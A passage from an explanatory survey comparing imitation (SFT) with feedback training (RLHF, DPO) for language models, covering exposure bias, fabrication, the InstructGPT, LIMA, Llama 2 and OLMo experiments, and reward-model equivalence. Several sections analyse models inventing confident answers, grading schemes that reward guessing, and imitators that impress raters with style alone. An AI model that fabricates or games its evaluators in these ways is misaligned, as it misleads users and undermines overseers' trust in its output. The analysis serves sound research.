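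Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which corrections help enormously. The expert's first move is so intricate that copying it takes a great many demonstrations, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. A learner trained with DAgger can ignore the first move and learn the repair. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived.

Mistakes may be harder to repair in text than on a racetrack, where a driver who drifts can steer back into lane. A language model can't delete a token it has written. It can retract a false claim in the next sentence, which does little harm if the user only wants the right answer. But a user who asked for a letter ready to send can't send one that contains a false claim and its retraction, so u is about as large as it can be. Demonstrations are also a poor source of examples of retraction, since people can fix their mistakes before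 submitting a reply. Models that write out their working before they answer can recover more easily, because a mistake in the working need not reach the user.

### Drift in long outputs

Theory leaves open how much drift happens in practice. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured it by comparing a model's average log loss per token on human text with its entropy, which is the same average over text the model writes itself. They call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Unlike confidence calibration, this doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to repeat itself.

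Cao and colleagues gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution, and let it write up to about 1,000 tokens. They used 5,000 examples of each kind and four families of pretrained models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models' log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end. When the models wrote their own continuations, entropy rose, so their text became steadily less predictable than human text at the same point.

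Larger models did little better on prose. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, the gap between entropy and log loss on Wikipedia and stories hardly changed with size. In the newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it scaled with roughly the −0.13 power of model size, so a model ten times larger had a gap about 26 percent smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.35, which makes the gap about 55 percent smaller for the same increase in size. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster with size because developers changed the mix of training text, but most developers have not published the details.

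A toy model could explain the difference between prose and code. In it, a language model goes off course for good whenever it writes a token that it saw only once in training. If the r-th most common token's frequency is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of writing a token seen only once falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps, because a larger dataset keeps adding new rare tokens. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, near the measured value. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the relationship.

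Users of chatbots seldom see this drift because developers correct for it, usually by suppressing unlikely tokens when sampling, for instance by lowering the temperature. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy, and in the largest models it left entropy too low. Both methods raised log loss on human text, which means that the model covered less of what people write. The models had gone through differing mixtures of SFT and feedback training, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Cao and colleagues also prove that the drift can in principle be removed without raising log loss. Their procedure makes a token less probable if the text likely to follow it would have high entropy, but it is impractical because it requires a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

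Exposure bias is therefore visible in pretrained models that sample freely, and scale alone reduces it slowly. But rising entropy is only an indirect sign of declining quality, and current products don't sample freely.

### What the writer knew and the model does not

Demonstrations pose a second difficulty, even for a model that never goes off course. Suppose a shop trains a model on replies by its support staff. A customer asks about a refund, and an agent checks the account and replies that the refund went out on Tuesday. The training text contains the question and the answer but not the account page. An argument about what imitation does in such cases circulates among AI alignment researchers.

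Let h stand for whatever the writer knew that the model can't see. The best the model can do by log loss is to average over the possibilities:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(h | prompt) · P(reply | prompt, h)

Sampling from the left side is the same as drawing h at random according to its probability, then writing what a person who knew h would write. If 30 percent of refunds go out on a Tuesday, the model will write "Tuesday" in 30 percent of its replies. Its probabilities are accurate, but each reply states the day as flatly as the agent did, so a reader can't tell that it is a guess.

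The same reasoning applies to asking questions. Support staff don't ask customers for a date they can look up, so a model that imitates them won't ask either, even though it needs to. A model that knows more than its demonstrators did will instead ask for information it doesn't need or give a worse answer than it could. A skill can also count as h. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that uses one equally rarely will get sums wrong.

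This is hard to dispute for an ideal imitator, because the equation is an identity of probability theory. How much it matters depends on the request. Suggesting ways to regain enthusiasm for a career takes little private knowledge, whereas answering a question about someone's account depends almost entirely on it. Developers can put the account page in the prompt, which solves the problem for refunds, but they have to think of everything the demonstration's writer relied on, and they get no warning from the model if they forget something. A more capable model still has the problem as long as its knowledge differs from its demonstrators'.

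Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described a related failure in 2021 and called it delusion. Once the model has written "Tuesday", it predicts the rest of the text partly from that word. In the training data, a date from an agent was strong evidence about the account, because the agent had checked it. So the model continues as if the date were settled, perhaps adding that the money should arrive by Friday. Its effective probability for Tuesday has risen from 30 percent to nearly 100 percent without any new information. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own words as interventions instead of observations, so that writing "Tuesday" leaves the probability of Tuesday at 30 percent. As in exposure bias, the model's own output misleads it, but delusion can happen even when the text so far looks exactly like a demonstration.

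If the reward in reinforcement learning depends on being right, a model that lacks the information scores higher by asking or hedging than by guessing. But this requires a reward that tracks the truth, and there is a risk of overoptimising a learned reward. The usual KL penalty doesn't direct training towards better hedging in particular, since it penalises that change at the same rate as any other shift in the model's probabilities.

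### How SFT can teach fabrication

John Schulman, then at OpenAI, popularised a version of this argument about factual questions in a talk, and *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets it out at length. Here, a model knows an answer if it can give that answer reliably before fine-tuning. When a demonstration pairs a question with an answer the model knows, SFT strengthens the model's habit of drawing on its knowledge. When the model doesn't know the answer, SFT still pushes it to produce one. The model may memorise the pair, which is harmless but of little use for other questions, or it may learn more generally to produce a plausible name or date whether or not it knows the answer.

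Goldberg had first considered other arguments for reinforcement learning. One is that SFT penalises a model for wording a correct answer differently from the demonstrator. This didn't persuade him, because SFT works well in practice. He gave more weight to the fact that demonstrations contain only positive examples. A careless demonstrator can leave a learner with a wrong idea by omitting the case that would refute it, but the learner will eventually discover the error if it tries its own answers and finds out which are wrong.

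Some invented numbers illustrate the argument about fabrication. A writer answers 95 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other five. The model has learned 60 of the answers. If it also learns to answer as often as the writer, it must guess on at least 35 questions. Suppose it guesses on exactly 35 and a fifth of its guesses are right. The table compares it with a model that abstains instead of guessing and with one that never abstains. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

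| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as often as the writer | 67 | 28 | 5 | 67 | −17 |
| Abstains when it doesn't know | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |

If the penalty for an error is 3 points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75 percent. Guesses that are right a fifth of the time fall far short of that. Imitation scores −17 because the model copies a rate of answering that was sensible given the writer's knowledge, and the model has less knowledge. Even with a penalty of a quarter of a point, these guesses would only break even, and any larger penalty favours abstaining.

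Goldberg points out that the problem also affects developers who train a model on replies from a stronger one, as many were starting to do with OpenAI's models in 2023. The two models have different knowledge, so the weaker one learns to make up answers to questions that only the stronger one could answer, and may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered.

### Filling the gap without reinforcement learning

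Goldberg claims too much when he concludes that training for truthful answers must use reinforcement learning and says that this argument, unlike his others, provably holds. Commenters on his post objected that full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, so it may teach the missing facts along with the answers, much as pretraining does. But this helps only with the facts in the demonstrations. The concern is about other questions, which the model has learned to answer without having the facts it needs. One commenter also noted that InstructGPT's SFT models fabricated less than its RLHF models in OpenAI's pooled results, so the argument's prediction does not always hold.

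A better objection is that developers can change the demonstrations. Goldberg's argument assumes that nobody knows what the model knows, but developers can find out a good deal by testing it. They can ask the model each question many times, keep the written answer if the model is usually right, and replace that answer with "I don't know" if not. In the example, the new demonstrations would contain answers to 60 questions and "I don't know" for the other 40. A model that imitated them perfectly would score 60 under either grading method, without any reinforcement learning.

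That procedure is a form of closed-loop feedback with an SFT loss at the end, rather than pure imitation of people, because the model's own answers determine what goes into the training data and someone has to judge them. The data also go out of date as training changes what the model knows. The argument shows that training needs information about the particular model, which a set of human replies can't contain, but reinforcement learning is only one way to supply it.

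Teaching abstention is also hard with reinforcement learning, because a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. Goldberg suggests starting with some SFT on abstentions, but worries that the model may then abstain too often under either method. He proposes a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for an abstention and a strongly negative one for an error, but warns that these are hard to balance.

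### Why a perfect fit to text produces errors

The objection that fine-tuning works like pretraining runs into another difficulty, because pretraining itself gives models a reason to fabricate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove this even for training text that contains no errors. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. The test for the easier task is a mixture of half true statements from the training distribution and half plausible errors picked at random. The language model serves as the classifier, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Then

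error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − calibration gap

V is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

Both kinds of misclassification imply errors in what the model writes. If the model wrongly accepts a fraction f of the possible errors, each of those has a probability above 1/E, so they make up at least a fraction f of its output. If it wrongly rejects true statements that make up a fraction g of the training text, a calibrated model must put about that much probability on statements below the threshold. True statements there can account for at most V/E, so the rest goes to errors. The error rate is therefore at least f + g, minus V/E and any calibration error, while the misclassification rate on the half-and-half mixture is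 (f + g)/2.

No pattern predicts a person's birthday, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. For facts like these, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This share is a classic statistical estimate of how much of the distribution the training data missed. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink as the data grow. They lower the 20 percent bound to about 18 percent with 100 million training examples, and to about 8 percent with one million.

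The calibration gap ties this result to imitation. Pretraining makes the gap small, because a model with a large one could lower its log loss just by scaling its probabilities up or down. But a model with a small gap has to state dates about as often as its training text does, including for people whose birthdays it never learned. It must then guess, just as a model that answers 95 questions but knows the answers to only 60 must guess at 35. Kalai and colleagues argue that wrong guesses are avoidable, contrary to a common claim. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make one. But it would be a very poor model of human text, and their theorem implies that any model that avoids these errors must be somewhat miscalibrated in their sense.

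### Grading that rewards guessing

Further training could therefore remove the errors. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala sees no reason in principle why it couldn't remove all of them. He and his co-authors attribute the remaining errors to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In the table, the model that always guesses ranks first when wrong answers carry no penalty and last when each one loses 3 points.

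Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may score below an answer that contains fabrications. A developer who picks the model version that scores best on such tests will tend to pick one that guesses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can build the same incentive into training, since a pass-or-fail check gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score.

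Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 50 percent the penalty is 1 point, and at 90 percent it is 9. (For 75 percent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Because the threshold is explicit, one model can do well at every setting by answering more freely when the penalty is lower. They call this behavioural calibration, and evaluators can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate across thresholds.

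Human comparisons don't come with a stated threshold. Whether they reward invention or abstention depends on whether the labellers can spot a false answer and how much they mind it. If the labellers can't check the facts and prefer a confident invention to "I don't know" 73 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score the invention 1 point higher. With the KL penalty weight β at 1, RLHF then multiplies the odds of inventing an answer rather than abstaining by 2.7. If the labellers check the facts and prefer the abstention 73 percent of the time, RLHF divides those odds by 2.7.

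## Experiments in which people compare replies from each training stage

Researchers can directly test how well replies fit what people want by giving models from different stages of training the same prompts and asking people which replies they prefer. OpenAI ran the two best-known experiments of this kind between 2020 and 2022, and in both, people clearly preferred the replies from feedback-trained models. But the models also differed in ways unrelated to feedback.

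### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary. They fine-tuned language models to reproduce those summaries, then trained some of these supervised baselines further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own.

The labellers preferred summaries by a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. They preferred summaries by a supervised model ten times as large 43 percent of the time. A perfect imitator would score 50 percent, because it would write good and bad summaries in the same proportions as the posters. The supervised model did slightly worse than the people it copied, and the feedback-trained model did better than them.

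Some of this advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. With length controlled for, labellers still preferred summaries from a 6.7 billion parameter feedback-trained model to the posters' own about 65 percent of the time.

The posters' summaries were not hard to beat, however. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the conference version of the paper, remarked that reference summaries of this kind are usually noisy. Posters wrote them for other Reddit readers, while the labellers judged them by OpenAI's instructions for a good summary. The supervised models never trained on summaries written to those instructions. The labellers could have written some, but Stiennon and colleagues did not include a supervised baseline that took as much labeller effort as the comparisons. Their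 experiment shows that training on feedback beats imitating Reddit users, but it did not test whether feedback beats imitating trained summarisers.

### InstructGPT's stages

InstructGPT improved on this in one respect, because OpenAI's contractors wrote the demonstrations to the company's own instructions. It also covered the whole range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues used a different set of prompts at each stage:

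| Stage | Training prompts | Share written by customers | What contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 12,725 | 11% | Written replies |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | Rankings of 4 to 9 replies |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,144 | 100% | Nothing |

During reinforcement learning the model wrote about 256,000 replies, roughly eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored all of them.

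Contractors compared replies to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Plain GPT-3 came last. GPT-3 with a prompt containing worked examples did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) did best. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good GPT-3 prompt, and the test used the one whose replies the reward model scored highest.

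Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and to the prompted version 71 percent of the time. They also preferred the replies of a 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175 billion parameter GPT-3. This is the paper's most quoted result, but it can't show what feedback adds to imitation, because the InstructGPT model had both SFT and RLHF while GPT-3 had neither.

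Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4 percent, plus or minus 2 points, against "our baseline", which their evaluation section defines as the 175 billion parameter SFT model. The figure appears in the full version of the paper, in a passage about other training datasets, but not in the same passage of the version published at NeurIPS.

A 73 percent preference is large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 1, the same as between the partly useful reply and the evasive one in the career example. The preference doesn't seem limited to the contractors who supplied the training data. OpenAI also hired contractors who had produced none of that data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

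Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with no KL penalty and to those trained with a strong one (β = 2). The best setting was around 0.01 to 0.02. Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning made little difference to contractors' preferences.

### Other differences between the SFT and RLHF models

The RLHF model was trained with reinforcement learning on prompts that resembled the test prompts much more closely than the SFT prompts did. All the reinforcement learning prompts came from customers, compared with 11 percent of the SFT prompts. For most of the other SFT prompts, contractors wrote an instruction with several examples, and OpenAI varied the examples to make multiple prompts from each instruction. The average prompt was 408 tokens long in the SFT data, 166 in the reinforcement learning data and 115 in the test.

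The demonstrations were also very short. The median length was 18 tokens, or about a dozen words, for prompts that contractors wrote, and 39 tokens for customers' prompts. A model trained to imitate these would tend to write briefly, which wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted five properly explained ideas for their career. The experiment didn't test how an SFT model would have done with careful, full-length demonstrations for the 31,000 customer prompts.

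In the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues also found that the choice of demonstrations matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language-processing tasks into instructions. Both models did worse than the SFT model with its 13,000 prompts, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

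Reinforcement learning also took more computation. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, while training the largest InstructGPT model took 60, about twelve times as much. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Both models took much less computation than pretraining GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

The 73 percent figure compares models that came from two different SFT runs, rather than one model before and after reinforcement learning. For the baseline, OpenAI trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the version whose replies the reward model scored highest. For RLHF, it started from a separate model trained with two epochs of SFT and some pretraining text mixed in. The difference in starting points probably matters less than the prompts, since Ouyang and colleagues report that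 the final models were not very sensitive to these choices.

The labels also necessarily differ, because contractors wrote replies for one stage and ranked replies for the other. This experiment alone therefore can't show whether the gain came from the judgments, the model's practice on its own text, the better-matched prompts or the extra training. It does show that OpenAI's feedback stage as a whole produced replies that people preferred.

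### Why ratings rose while validation loss got worse

Developers normally stop training when a model's validation loss, its loss on held-out data, begins to rise. Ouyang and colleagues found that this happened to their SFT models after one epoch. But the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings kept improving with more epochs, so the team trained for 16.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) also found in *LIMA*, a project led from Meta, that perplexity, another form of log loss, did not track the quality of their model's text. They therefore chose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using a development set of 50 prompts kept separate from the 300 test prompts.

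The likely reason is that validation loss measures how well the model predicts one particular person's wording, while raters judge what the model writes. Suppose nine out of ten tokens in a held-out reply are ones that most competent writers would choose, and the tenth is a quirk of the contractor who wrote it. After one epoch, the model gives the ordinary tokens a probability of 0.6 and the quirky ones 0.1, for an average loss of 0.69. After several more epochs, it gives the ordinary tokens 0.8 and the quirky ones 0.001. The average loss rises to 0.89 because log loss grows steeply as a probability approaches zero. But the model now picks the ordinary tokens more often, and the reply is no worse for a reader if its other tokens differ from the contractor's.

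These numbers are invented, and confirming the explanation would take an experiment that tracked both kinds of token through training. If the explanation is right, the model gets worse at imitation, as measured by its training objective, while becoming a better assistant. OpenAI's SFT baseline also partly reflected human preferences already, because OpenAI selected it using reward model scores. A baseline chosen by validation loss alone would probably have lost to InstructGPT by more.

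### How far careful demonstrations can go

The main evidence for imitation comes from LIMA. Zhou and colleagues made this model by fine-tuning Meta's pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves in a consistent style, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

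Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies with those of commercial models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's replies equal or better 65 percent of the time against OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003, 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves. They rated half of them excellent and found that 88 percent met the requirements of the prompt.

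"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explains the result with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach that style.

LIMA shows that imitation can produce a good assistant, but it doesn't show that feedback adds little. The commercial models in the comparison were all built on pretrained models other than LLaMA, so LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 because LLaMA was the better starting point. The experiment didn't include LLaMA 65B trained on the same 1,000 demonstrations and then with RLHF, which would have isolated the effect of feedback. It did include one other model built on LLaMA 65B, a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues trained on 52,000 demonstrations written by another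 language model. LIMA usually beat it with a fiftieth of the data, which is good evidence that the quality of demonstrations matters more than their number.

Much of that quality came from human judgment. For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues used the top answer to each highly rated question only if the site's users had given it a score of at least 10. In a separate experiment with a smaller LLaMA model, they removed the filters for quality and style, and the average helpfulness score, as rated by ChatGPT, fell by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's training didn't include any comparisons, but people had already compared many of its demonstrations with the alternatives. Similarly, in the career example, deleting the evasive replies before running SFT does about as well as moderate RLHF.

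Demonstrations can be especially efficient when the aim is to suit one person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduces DITTO, a method that treats a user's demonstrations as better than the model's own attempts. With four demonstrations, DITTO did as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO) with more than 500 preference pairs, even when the DPO model had first trained on the same demonstrations. When the pairs came from a model that hadn't trained on them, 500 were not enough to reach the user's style, because none of the replies being compared resembled it. The test was small, and one of the researchers played the user and supplied all the demonstrations and labels. DITTO also uses fresh samples from the model, so the result supports the value of demonstrations rather than of SFT alone.

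### Prompting without any training

If later training only selects a style, a good prompt might have the same effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) with a method called URIAL. They gave pretrained models a fixed prompt followed by the user's request. The prompt contained general instructions and as few as three example exchanges, all in the style of a helpful assistant. Strong pretrained models prompted this way scored as well as or better than versions trained with SFT, or with SFT and RLHF.

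Lin and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAI's models as judges, and later tests were less favourable to URIAL. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it fell behind instruction-tuned models on two established benchmarks, which also use model judges. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this. The prompt helped GPT-3 a good deal, but contractors still preferred the SFT model to prompted GPT-3, and they preferred InstructGPT to it by a wide margin.

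### Llama 2

When Meta's developers built Llama 2, a family of chat models, they stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations because the SFT model's replies were often as good as those their annotators wrote. They had the annotators compare replies instead and gathered over a million comparisons (Touvron et al., *Llama 2*, 2023).

The SFT model had more or less caught up with its demonstrators, which could be seen as a success for imitation. Its reward scores overlapped with those of the RLHF versions, but the lowest-scoring replies became rarer as RLHF continued. Touvron and colleagues explain that annotators vary in how well they write, and that an SFT model learns this whole range, including the worst. Annotators agree more readily on which of two replies is worse, so a reward model quickly learns to give bad replies low scores.

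This is what we would expect from the two objectives, but reward scores are weak evidence that users would notice the difference. Meta had trained its reward models to guide RLHF, so using them to compare SFT with RLHF favours the RLHF model. Meta also used GPT-4 to track progress between versions, and used human raters mainly to compare its finished models with other companies' products.

### Imitators that sound better than they are

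Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that people are not reliable judges of everything. They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70 percent of these models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Gudibande and colleagues then tested the same models on factual questions, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the imitation models had closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which were mostly what the crowd workers had rated. More imitation data helped little and could reduce factual accuracy, whereas starting from a larger pretrained model improved results.

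This makes the human ratings in LIMA's favour weaker evidence, because LIMA's raters were also crowd workers judging single replies. It is still consistent with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If fine-tuning on demonstrations changes a model's style but not its knowledge, we should expect imitators of ChatGPT to sound like ChatGPT without having its knowledge. The fall in accuracy is also what we should expect from Goldberg's argument about models that copy answers they have no basis for.

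The same weakness affects the evidence for RLHF. A model trained on raters' preferences has even more opportunity to learn whatever impresses raters. InstructGPT's 73 percent shows only which replies people liked, and those people could miss a false claim. The contractors' separate reports that InstructGPT fabricated less than GPT-3 offer some reassurance.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, crowd workers agreed with each other 82 percent of the time and with GPT-4 78 percent of the time, so GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for them. But a model judge that agrees with crowd workers may be swayed by the same features of a reply. GPT-4 did at least prefer LIMA's reply to its own in 19 percent of cases.

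### Open pipelines in 2025 and 2026

The experiments on InstructGPT and LIMA used models that are now several generations old. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the InstructGPT comparisons, because OpenAI never released the models. Some developers now publish a copy of their model from each stage of training. As *Represented but misread* (2026) describes, researchers can download OLMo 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), after pretraining, after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Copies of Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, are also available from each stage, but its developers used reinforcement learning before DPO.

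These pipelines separate two parts of InstructGPT's feedback stage, using preferences only in DPO and fresh samples only in RLVR. Ai2 based OLMo 2's later training on its Tülu 3 recipe. In Ai2's published results for Tülu 3, the 8 billion parameter model's AlpacaEval score nearly tripled between SFT and DPO and barely changed with RLVR. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's replies to those of a fixed baseline model, with a correction for length.

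OLMo 3, released in late 2025, shows a similar pattern. The AlpacaEval score of its 7 billion parameter Instruct model roughly doubled with DPO and then fell slightly in the final reinforcement learning stage, while its mathematics scores rose at both steps. Training on preferences after SFT therefore still improves replies a great deal, at least as scored by a model judge, while training on checkable answers mostly helps with tasks that have such answers.

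It is less clear that the gain from DPO comes from human feedback. For many of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Ai2 took the preferred reply from a large language model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, without having a person compare them. The gain may therefore partly reflect training models to write in ways that another model rates highly. These scores also do not include human comparisons like those in the InstructGPT paper.

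The SFT stage has changed just as much. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 939,344 prompts in the SFT mix for the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, about 74 times as many as InstructGPT had. For a later mix, Ai2 removed prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, because training on them had led the model to invent its own cutoff. For some synthetic mathematics sets, it also had a model solve each problem five times and kept only the problems where a majority of the attempts agreed. Training still used the plain imitation loss, but developers had changed the demonstrations based on what models did.

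Pretrained models have improved too. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports clear gains over OLMo 2 in science, mathematics and code before any SFT, and credits them largely to more technical material in pretraining. Comparing finished models from different years would mix these gains with any gains from later stages, so it is useful to have copies of a single model from every stage.

Even with those copies, the first step is hard to measure fairly. A pretrained model often doesn't answer a question unless the prompt includes examples, and the examples affect the style of the answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which follows OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through their training stages on 263 prompts, therefore tests each pretrained model with two versions of the prompt. One has three examples with their lists and bold type intact, and the other has the same examples in plain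 text. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistake formatting copied from the prompt for something the model had learned in pretraining.

The later stages are easier to compare because each model can answer the same prompt unaided, but each stage also uses different data. OLMo 3 partly avoids this problem. Ai2 trained three lines of models from the same 7 billion parameter pretrained model, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. Comparing them rules out differences in pretraining. However, the conversation and reasoning lines differ in both their demonstrations and their preference pairs, so a gap between them can't be attributed to either alone.

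## Experiments that isolate what feedback training adds

InstructGPT's feedback stage introduced people's preferences between replies, negative examples (replies that training makes less probable), on-policy samples and a separate reward model all at once. Researchers have since tried to separate the effects of these ingredients by comparing methods that use only some of them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether they use negative examples and on-policy samples. The table also covers preferences and separate reward models.

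| Method | Preference labels | Negative examples | On-policy samples | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred replies | Yes | No | No | No |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SFT on the model's own best-scoring replies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| On-policy DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Learning from rejected replies

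The simplest way to use preference labels is to run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred reply in each pair and discard the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the rejected reply too, making it less probable relative to the preferred one. Tajwar and colleagues compared the two methods on fixed sets of pairs, starting with artificial tasks in which they set the reward. DPO did far better when the best reply was the shortest possible one, which the starting model rarely wrote, but the two methods did about equally well when the best reply was of average length for the dataset.

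Results on realistic preference data were similar to those of the first task. DPO improved the starting model much more than SFT on preferred replies did, for both Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, and Mistral 7B. Reward models judged the replies in place of people.

SFT on preferred replies also made the rejected replies more probable, presumably because the two replies in a pair have a lot in common. DPO widened the gap in probability between them. With Pythia, it made both replies less probable, but with Mistral, where a pair might contain a GPT-4 reply and a weaker one from GPT-3.5, it made the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less.

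When both replies become less probable, the lost probability goes to replies outside the dataset, which nobody has judged. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with only three possible replies. DPO can minimise its loss with a model that writes the preferred reply 10 percent of the time, the rejected reply never, and a third reply 90 percent of the time, even though the reference model never writes the third. This is possible because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) would not produce this model, because its KL penalty is infinite for a reply that the reference model never writes.

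### Why a reward model should make no difference

The proof by Swamy and colleagues that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produce the same model depends mainly on the assumption that reward models and language models can express the same functions. This means that for every reward model, there is a language model whose log-probability for each whole reply equals the reward, and vice versa. The assumption is a reasonable approximation because developers often build both models from the same network and start them from the same SFT checkpoint. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

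The simplest version of the theorem has no reference model. Reinforcement learning then maximises

E[r(y)] + H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's replies. To train the language model directly, developers minimise the reward model's usual loss on the comparisons, with log π in place of r. Both kinds of training search the same functions, so they find the same one, and r = log π̂, where π̂ is the directly trained model. Reinforcement learning then makes each reply's probability proportional to exp(r). But exp(log π̂) is just π̂, so reinforcement learning ends exactly where direct training did.

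For the career example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best language model then gives evasive replies 9 percent of the time, partly useful ones 24 percent and direct ones 67 percent. Direct training fits three probabilities whose logarithms are 1 apart, which gives the same percentages. With the 50/30/20 reference model included, both methods give 18/29/53, provided the language model can represent that mix. The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, whichever replies they cover.

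The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, also suggests that on-policy sampling should add nothing. Processing a dataset can't create information about its source. The reward model was fitted only to the original human comparisons, so even a million new replies scored by it contain no new human judgment. Fitting the reward model may also have lost some of the information in those comparisons. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best language model for it without sampling any replies.

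This argument applies only while the human data stay fixed. If people compare replies from the updated model, or a program checks its answers, new information enters the training.

### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on about 117,000 summaries. They then trained the resulting checkpoint with ordinary DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They also trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and comparisons, adding only a final layer that outputs a score.

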